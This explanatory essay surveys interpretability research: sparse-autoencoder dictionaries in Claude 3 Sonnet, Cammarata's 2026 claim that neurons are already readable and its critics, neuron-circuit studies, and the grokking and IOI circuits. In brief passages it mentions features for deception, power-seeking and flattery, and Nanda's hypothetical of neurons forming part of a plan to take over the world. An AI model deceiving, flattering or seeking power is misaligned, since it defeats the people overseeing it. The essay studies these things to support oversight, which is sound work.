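In the pentagon, a dictionary with all five directions could rebuild the activations for feature 1 alone exactly, either as 1 × d₁ or as 1.62 × d₂ + 1.62 × d₅. The second term is λ for the first option and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the correct one. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, the second term is 2λ for the correct answer, d₁ + d₃, and only 0.62λ for the wrong one, 0.62 × d₂. The autoencoder finds the true features only when they also give the smallest penalty. Exact coincidences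 like this one should be rarer in thousands of dimensions, but nobody can check this by looking.

The penalty also makes every strength a little too low. With a single active entry of length 1, the best strength is λ/2 below the true one.

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger mathematical methods for this problem but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle enormous amounts of data and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract features the network couldn't use. An autoencoder is built much like one of the network's MLP layers, so it should be about as good as that layer at separating overlapping features.

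Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single measure of whether a dictionary was good, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied on several signals, including how often the features were active, how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, and whether the features made sense to them, so human judgement was part of the method from the beginning.

### 2023: one layer, 512 neurons

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported training autoencoders on 8 billion activation lists from a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 entries to 131,072, and they mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

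The neurons were mixed, as the hypothesis predicts. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionary's entries were much more specific, and the team examined a few in detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was most active.

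Many neurons contributed to this feature, 27 of them with a sizeable weight. The neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team searched for neurons with Arabic among their top 20 examples, they found one, and only one of its 20 examples was Arabic. Someone studying neurons alone would almost certainly have missed the feature. Storing languages this way fits the theory, because text is rarely in two languages at once, so the languages seldom interfere.

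The team trained the autoencoder without using the model's predictions, so they could use those predictions as an independent check. When they set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a full stop. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a feature whose activity correlated with the first feature's at 0.91. Astral Codex Ten reports a median correlation of 0.72 when the team matched each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other.

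These are good results, but the team chose features that were easy to test. A simple program can recognise Arabic characters but not "text about fantasy games". Team members also graded a broader sample of 412 neurons and features by hand, and on average found the features fairly easy to interpret. Using a one-layer model also favours the method, because each feature affects the model's output almost linearly.

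Even with the dictionaries, it remained unclear how many features there were. The dictionary with 512 entries had a single feature for "the" in mathematical writing, while one with 16,384 entries had separate features for "the" in machine learning, in complex analysis, and in topology and abstract algebra. All of these features are understandable, but the splitting makes it harder to believe that each entry is a basic unit of the network. Researchers have since raised more serious doubts about how stable these dictionaries are and how much of the network's activations they fail to reconstruct.

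### 2024: millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Results from a one-layer model are weak evidence of whether the method would work on a commercial one. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

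On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, less than a thousandth of a percent of the largest dictionary. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But 65% of the largest dictionary's entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working entries.

Many of the features were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. Anthropic's examples include features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese and Greek, and in photographs, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the dictionary only on text. A feature for transport infrastructure covered trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. The team also found features related to security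 flaws in code, deception, power-seeking and flattery, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

The team could no longer test such features with a simple program, so they used a language model. For each of four features, they gave Claude 3 Opus, a more capable Anthropic model, a proposed description and about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. Opus rated how well each text matched the description, and the team checked some of its ratings by hand. The texts with the strongest activations all matched well. The researchers had again chosen features that were simple to describe, and said these four weren't representative.

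The ratings were much lower for weaker activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own rating for the median text that activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature was "irrelevant". The critic compares naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues say that weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so the feature may be something like "famous landmark, especially this one". Bricken and colleagues had argued in 2023 that strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions most. That argument is a reasonable defence of the label for some purposes, but a poor basis for claiming that the feature is active only when the bridge comes up.

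In the best-known experiment, Anthropic turned up the strength of the bridge feature in Claude, and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge whatever people asked. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, the model claimed to be the bridge when the feature was high enough. This is strong evidence that the feature affects what the model says in the way its label predicts. However, the critic notes that the researchers had fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the feature does in an ordinary conversation, where it is weak or absent.

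### 2025 and 2026: the search for controls

Researchers have since used dictionaries on harder questions. Features from a learned dictionary led Gurnee and colleagues to the curved representation of character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is among the best uses of a dictionary so far, because the features gave the team the start of an explanation that they could test in other ways. Shi and colleagues also describe transcoders, which apply the same idea to what a part of the network computes instead of what it contains. Dictionaries have done less well in practical use, where simpler methods often match them.

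The most troubling result comes from 2026. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and his co-workers trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points, and that these scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. This may be partly because an autoencoder can still learn when to activate each entry, even if the entry's direction is nearly arbitrary. An entry that is active only on Arabic text will get a good description whether or not the network uses its direction.

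The results for the Arabic feature and the Golden Gate Bridge still hold, because in both cases researchers changed the feature and saw the predicted change in the output. But high average scores are much weaker evidence than they seemed. Millions of readable entries could partly reflect patterns in the text, which are readable because people wrote it. The case for superposition in real models is also weaker, since some of it rested on how well the dictionaries worked. Some researchers now think superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed neurons.

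Researchers lack a realistic network whose features they already know. Elhage and colleagues suggested that even a poorly performing language model without superposition could serve as a reference. Researchers could train a narrower model to imitate its internal activations, which would force the features to overlap, and then train a sparse autoencoder on the narrower model. They would check how many of the known features the resulting dictionary recovered, compared with a dictionary of random directions. If the trained dictionary recovered most of them and the random one didn't, there would be good reason to trust the entries found in Claude. If the trained dictionary were full of readable entries that don't exist in the original model, there would be strong reason to doubt the Claude entries.

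## Whether single neurons were understandable all along

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed unreadable. If the dictionaries are less reliable than they looked, researchers may have given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that they did. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, and he presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. He had earlier helped convince the field of the opposite view. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, and in 2023 he started an OpenAI project that tried to explain a language model's neurons and succeeded with very few.

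### Cats, cars and the letter V

Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. As the blogger thezvi quotes him, he reopened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spent a few seconds wondering what single thing the neuron might detect. He decided it was a V shape, which is the outline of both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

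A neuron that merely combined cats with cars should ignore other pointed objects. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that this one also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The V description fits these cases, but they cover only a few images. A larger test would use thousands of V shapes on unfamiliar objects, along with cats and cars in poses that hide the V, to check whether the neuron's response depends more on the shape or the object.

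Cammarata seems to have softened the claim since. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. On that reading, everyone agrees on which images excite the neuron, but they disagree about whether the V shape makes those images one group, and therefore whether a person could guess what else belongs in it.

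He says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. He advises anyone stuck on a neuron to describe it without using groups of nouns. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", meaning that a neuron often lets some information into a region of the network and keeps other information out.

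Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks random until someone points out that Italy makes all of them. The example also illustrates the main danger of the approach, which is that people can find something in common among almost any six things if they look long enough. Annotators have already found meanings in arbitrary directions in BERT. "Made in Italy" would be a good explanation only if the neuron also responded to Italian products that weren't on the list and ignored similar products from other countries.

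Cammarata withdraws a second piece of evidence from *Zoom In*. In 2019 he and Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

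If he is right, the field's original example of superposition in a real network was a mistake. The theory doesn't depend on that example, because Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in toy networks whose features they had chosen. It also covers more than neurons. Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, judging by the counts in a later study and the share of neurons they represent. Each neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to a residual stream only a few thousand numbers long, so those lists must overlap, even if every neuron is understandable.

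### Offshoots instead of mixtures

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization in place of superposition. A neuron starts with one pattern and grows related offshoots during training, the way a tree branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a mixture, but following its training could explain why each addition came next. Cammarata and his co-authors had suggested this idea in a 2021 paper on neurons that respond to both pictures and words, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

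He describes the two theories as near opposites, because generalization groups similar things and superposition groups unrelated ones, but generalization can also group things that seem unrelated. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" joins related things, yet the two ends have nothing obvious in common, and a long enough chain could join almost anything. A neuron can therefore be polysemantic because of recursive generalization. Still, if the neuron grew outwards from cars, knowing that it detects cars would tell a researcher roughly where to look for its other meanings, which it would not do if the grouping were arbitrary.

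Sometimes a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things only because the observer has missed what they share. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly fired on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali had the same explanation. A tool that displayed only the raw text would not have shown the connection.

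His most substantial evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools for examining the later layers and flaws in the architecture that made those layers overflow. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret after retraining with ordinary improvements that engineers have since found to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data.

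Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, where the two theories make different predictions. When the toy networks were short of room, they stored unrelated features on top of one another once those features were rare enough. He reports that the small versions of InceptionV1 didn't do this. In them, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into neurons for specific cars.

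This is a good experiment, and fits Olah's old expectation that better networks have crisper concepts. But it doesn't show that the original network was clean. Retraining the original architecture still produces messy deep layers, and Cammarata claims only that the worst neurons he followed there had expanded to cover reasonable neighbouring concepts. He also judged for himself which neurons were easy to interpret. And an image classifier with 1,000 categories has far fewer rare things to represent than a language model does, so it is under less pressure to overlap them.

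Other studies of older networks are less favourable to neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, including the curve detectors that *Zoom In* had showcased. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the known family and would have been missed by inspecting neurons alone. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet learned badly, since bad learning is one of his explanations for messy neurons. Olah had also found AlexNet harder to read than InceptionV1.

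That answer works less well for language models, where results from 2023 were mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In the early layers, the models represented many features in superposition, as combinations of a few neurons. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature. If this is still true of larger models, studying single neurons is a good way to find some concepts but not others.

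### Four steps to a solvable problem

Cammarata puts his whole argument in four steps, which thezvi quotes:

1. Networks use one learning principle instead of two, or close enough to one that nothing prevents ordinary science on them.
2. With modern models and tools, that science goes much better than most people expect.
3. Understanding compounds, so the work gets easier as the map fills in. A network's own mechanisms should at least be part of the toolkit.
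4. This might be most of what researchers need, and interpretability might be far more tractable than they assumed, possibly soon. He labels this step highly speculative.

The practical advice does not require every neuron to follow a single principle, so evidence that some do not does little to weaken the advice. Researchers can study neurons productively even if a tenth of them are true mixtures, much as biologists study genes although some genes have several unrelated effects.

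Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, in which every solved part constrains the rest. He thinks larger models make this easier because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He also thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to find one vague concept such as "deception" among unknown neurons, since deceptive behaviour probably depends on finer parts that nobody would think to look for. Hendrycks and Hiscott would object that a map of millions of neurons is still too big to hold in mind. Cammarata's answer is to scale up the work by having AI agents run the experiments.

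The crossword comparison is encouraging partly because every crossword has a solution that fits all the clues. Wrong explanations of neurons can also support one another. If a researcher mislabels an early neuron, a wrong reading of the next one looks more plausible, and only an experiment on the network would reveal the error.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with the project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Thezvi calls the comparison a mismatch, and there are several reasons to agree.

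One is the unit. In older models a neuron's activation is mostly positive or close to zero. Most current models use a different kind of neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The first sum passes through SiLU, a smooth function that works as a gate by leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinking negative ones towards zero. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, SiLU gives −0.14, and the activation is only −0.3 when u · x is 2. A strongly negative activation subtracts the neuron's fixed list from the stream instead of adding it, and may have an entirely different meaning from a strongly positive one.

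Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, which is reasonable because they have opposite effects on the stream. But a neuron that means one thing when positive and an unrelated thing when negative then counts as two clean poles. If each pole had an independent 90% chance of being clean, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

The standard for success also changed. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. Most of the descriptions did poorly when the predictions were compared with the real activations. Deciding that a neuron has "one main job" is easier, because a description such as "words to do with ships" may be true of a neuron and still be too vague to predict how strongly it responds to a given word.

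Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons and estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so most of the increase from 1.7% to 90% appeared without any change of model. Better tools and a looser standard each explain some of it. The two figures can't show how much each contributed, but rerunning the 2023 test with the new descriptions would.

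Cammarata acknowledges how much the number depends on such choices. One neuron in the audits responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. Another responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and the technology of the period. Whether these neurons have one job or several depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. The *Titanic* neuron also appeared to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the small sets he examined more closely aren't arbitrary mixtures.

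He says the number should be taken as a rough pointer, and that he cut it from a draft but put it back because early readers felt lost without one. That is a fair use for it, but unfortunately people repeated the number more than any other part of the essay.

### The reaction in October

Several people at OpenAI called the essay historic. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, and one observer quoted by thezvi summed up their verdict, including Leo Gao's, as "it's... fine". Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

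Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. Hindustan Times reports that he doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Similarly, someone could know what every word in a letter means without knowing that the letter was a threat until they read the words in order. Cammarata doesn't claim that labels are enough, since he wants researchers to study how neurons connect.

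IBTimes UK reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable and didn't accept the essay's conclusions. Thezvi interprets him as having slightly lowered his estimate of the risk from AI. His position in *AGI Ruin* gives him some reason to do that, because the claim that models' matrices are inscrutable is much weaker if current models really have mostly readable neurons. This wouldn't affect his claims that reading a dangerous plan doesn't teach anyone to build a safe system, and that the worst mismatches concern how a system evaluates its own actions.

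Goodfire also had a commercial reason to welcome the essay. IBTimes UK puts its valuation at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and customers will pay more for interpretability if networks are easy to interpret. But Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* shows that the company had earlier built its own tools on a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata was arguing against a method his employer had used, so the essay is harder to dismiss as marketing. Having other people repeat the measurements would be a better response to the conflict of interest.

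### The companion paper

On 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues, 2026) supplied the technical evidence that sceptics had asked for. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They asked whether neurons would fail as units of explanation in any of three ways: individual neurons might have no identifiable role, respond to too wide a range of inputs to summarise, or be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict.

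To test the first possibility, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass through the model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range. A researcher who understands a neuron's strong activations therefore understands most of what it contributes to ordinary predictions.

For the second, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. They grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Counting modes is a better way to count a neuron's meanings than looking at its strongest examples, because it depends partly on how the network uses the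 neuron. The team still says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The third part tested descriptions that AI agents had written in plain language. The results were as follows:

| Test | What the description had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Let another model tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Let a model predict the activation at each token, for strong activations | Recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that could be recovered |
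| Writing new text | Lead to text that excites the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

The detection result is the least demanding, because random text is usually about something unrelated to the neuron. Someone who knew only that a neuron had "something to do with Colorado" would do well. The figure also looks better than it is because strong activations are rare. Suppose one passage in 100 excites the neuron, and a description is right 95% of the time both on passages that excite it and on passages that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495, so only about one in six of the passages it picked out would excite the neuron.

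Simulating a neuron's activations from its description is harder. To test this, the team ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and measured how much of the damage disappeared when they put in the simulated activations. This undid 73% of the damage, so the descriptions capture much of what matters about when a neuron fires strongly. That doesn't mean they explain 73% of the model, because the score covers only strong activations and counts the most that could be restored as 100%.

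The third result is the most impressive because the text was new. If a description only summarised the known examples, there would be no particular reason to expect it to lead to new ones. But exciting a neuron very strongly tests its main meaning and can easily miss a rare second one.

### What a neuron adds, not what excites it

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, took up the same question by asking what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires, whereas most studies ask what makes it fire. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had done more than almost anyone to promote dictionaries, and published it on 23 November.

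One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the evangelist John. The neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts if you consider only its inputs. An automatic description of what excites the neuron didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap take up three reasons that researchers had given for abandoning neurons:

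| Reason for abandoning neurons | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| A neuron fires on unrelated inputs | It contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled |
| Layers represent the same concept differently | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts |

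They tested the claims by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, so the evidence doesn't rest on labels alone. But the first result is about what a neuron contributes on a single occasion. A neuron that added one concept in one text and a different concept in another, but never both at once, would pass this test and still be hard to give a single name.

The finding about facts helps with a problem the Google DeepMind team couldn't solve, how neurons look up an athlete's sport. If the neurons involved in recalling a fact mostly represent concepts related to it, the lookup is less mysterious than it seemed, though a list of relevant neurons doesn't explain why their contributions add up to the right answer and not a related wrong one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the pair also tested neurons as safety tools. They were generally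 better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

### As few neurons as dictionary entries

One argument against neurons was that explaining a behaviour took far too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* in January 2026, nine months before Cammarata's essay. Four of them work at Transluce, the lab that traced the mistake about 9.11 and 9.9, and two of those four also work at Stanford University.

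They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their importance for this choice on 300 pairs of sentences, then kept only the top neurons and set the rest to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured how well the remaining circuit C did:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

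Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every candidate part set to its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 0 for the averaged model and 4.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test averages out the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. That score should fall to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, which is roughly the number of sparse autoencoder features needed for the same task.

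Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers measured the output of the MLP, where W_out has already combined the neurons and no single entry has a special role. Individual activations just before W_out do have a special role, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Switching to those activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations for each input.

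Unlike dictionary features, neurons are part of the network itself, so they leave no reconstruction error. That doesn't make them easier to read, because a circuit of 200 neurons could in principle consist entirely of unreadable ones. The task is also small, since the model only has to choose between two forms of a verb. The averaged neurons still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

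### How many neurons for one token

If neurons are individually readable, it matters how many of them a person or an AI agent has to read. Goodfire's companion paper had measured this number in only one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post from a pseudonymous account, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured the share of its neurons that the model had to keep for every token.

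The share fell as models grew, which supports Goodfire. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The two facts fit together because the models have very different numbers of neurons:

14,000 / 0.379 ≈ 37,000 neurons in the smallest model

286,000 / 0.215 ≈ 1,330,000 neurons in the largest

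1,330,000 / 37,000 ≈ 36 times as many neurons

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20 times as many needed per token

The other families of ordinary models, which don't use experts, followed the same pattern over narrower ranges of size:

| Family | Smallest to largest | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
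| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew much more slowly than the number of weights, but it is still very large. At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to look through the 286,000 neurons for a single token. Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons doesn't contradict this, because it preserved one choice between two verb forms, while inneratom-ai tried to preserve nearly everything the model does.

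The comparison across sizes may be slightly unfair to large models. Their loss is lower, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase and harder to stay within. Neurons also recur from token to token, so an agent that had described all 1.3 million once could look them up instead of studying them again.

The study also qualifies the companion paper's headline number. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, or 7.8%, but left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Once inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still a small minority but about one and a half times the original 7.8%.

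Another caveat is that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. A neuron that receives only computer code can hardly respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The sorting therefore seems to account for much of the apparent clarity in those models. inneratom-ai hadn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, and warned that the result might not carry over because the choice of expert in that model depends much less on the token itself.

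None of this measures whether a neuron has one meaning. A network can need a great many neurons for each token even if each one has a clear job, so the post's title overstates what its experiments show. inneratom-ai invited Goodfire to point out mistakes and announced a second study that will label neurons and test the 90% figure directly.

The most informative version of that study would define "one main job" in advance and have people without a stake in the answer apply the definition. Researchers would write a description of each neuron from half of its activations, including weak ones, then test it on the other half and on passages that nearly fit, such as text about Utah for a Colorado neuron. They would put random directions through the same procedure, as Tigges and colleagues did for part of their work. If neurons clearly beat random directions and about nine in ten neurons passed,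 in both small and very large models, Cammarata's description of modern networks would be right, whatever is true of InceptionV1. If most of the advantage over random directions disappeared once weak activations and near misses counted, Nanda would be right that the essay had defined a single meaning too loosely.

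## Recovered circuits and how far a computation can be followed

Knowing what every neuron in a network responds to isn't enough to explain how the neurons produce an answer together. *Zoom In* claimed that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a large model's computations come in pieces a person could grasp. So far, researchers have followed a computation almost from end to end in very small networks, but only partly in larger ones.

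### Adding on a circle

The most complete case is a clock-arithmetic network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the right answer is 17.

The network represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores that angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). With k = 14, and ignoring full turns, the angle for 50 is 70° and the angle for 80 is 328°. They add up to 398°, which is the same position as 38°, the angle for 17 (50 + 80 − 113). The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number moves its angle by a whole number of turns.

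The network holds sines and cosines rather than angles, so it can't add the angles directly. Its attention heads and neurons multiply instead:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the output weights then compute:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, this last step is only a weighted sum. The result is 1 when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, and less than 1 otherwise.

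One wave is not enough. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore adds up five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They all peak at the right answer and mostly disagree elsewhere. If the five waves count equally, the scores for 50 + 80 are:

| Answer c | Distance from 17 | Sum of the five waves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 5.00 |
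| 18 | 1 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 8 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 16 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores more than 2.59. The network also scales the waves up, so the softmax gives the right answer almost all the probability.

Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that this is what happens. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five waves, with a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. When they removed the five waves, the network did no better than chance, whereas removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and using it in place of the scores reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The unexplained 5% therefore seems to have been mostly noise.

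Knowing the circuit also let the team track learning that the network's answers did not show. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right and almost none of the others, until after around 10,000 passes through the data it suddenly generalised, an effect known as grokking. The team tracked how well the five waves alone would do and found that the wave method had been growing steadily long before the jump. The jump came when training removed the parts of the network that had memorised the examples.

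This network performed a single task, and the researchers could list every possible input. Even so, their success depended on describing the numbers in the right way. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime had seemed to need every frequency at once, which suggested a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that impression to the use of a tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, and multiplying has become adding exponents. When analysed in terms of these exponents, the multiplication network is as orderly as the addition network. A computation can look disordered because the researcher has chosen the wrong description, so failure to read a network does not prove that it is unreadable.

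Networks don't always learn the same circuit for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. A researcher who understands one addition network can make a strong guess about the next one, but still has to check.

### Twenty-six attention heads

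The classic circuit in a real language model comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A person could do this by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one left over. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that the model does something similar.

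They started from the output and worked backwards, replacing the signal from one head to another with the signal from a sentence about three unrelated people. A large drop in the preference for "Mary" meant that the connection mattered. This led them to 26 heads in seven classes:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and look back at the first. Induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, reach the same result by a different route.
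- Four S-inhibition heads carry the information that "John" appeared twice to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from him.
- Three name mover heads look back at the names that remain and copy the one they attend to, usually "Mary".
- Two negative name movers push against the right answer. The team guessed that this keeps the model from being overconfident.
- Eight backup name movers mostly do little until someone switches the name movers off.

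Earlier heads mainly pass later heads the position of the first "John", and the later heads avoid that position whatever name is there. The team confirmed this by changing names and positions separately.
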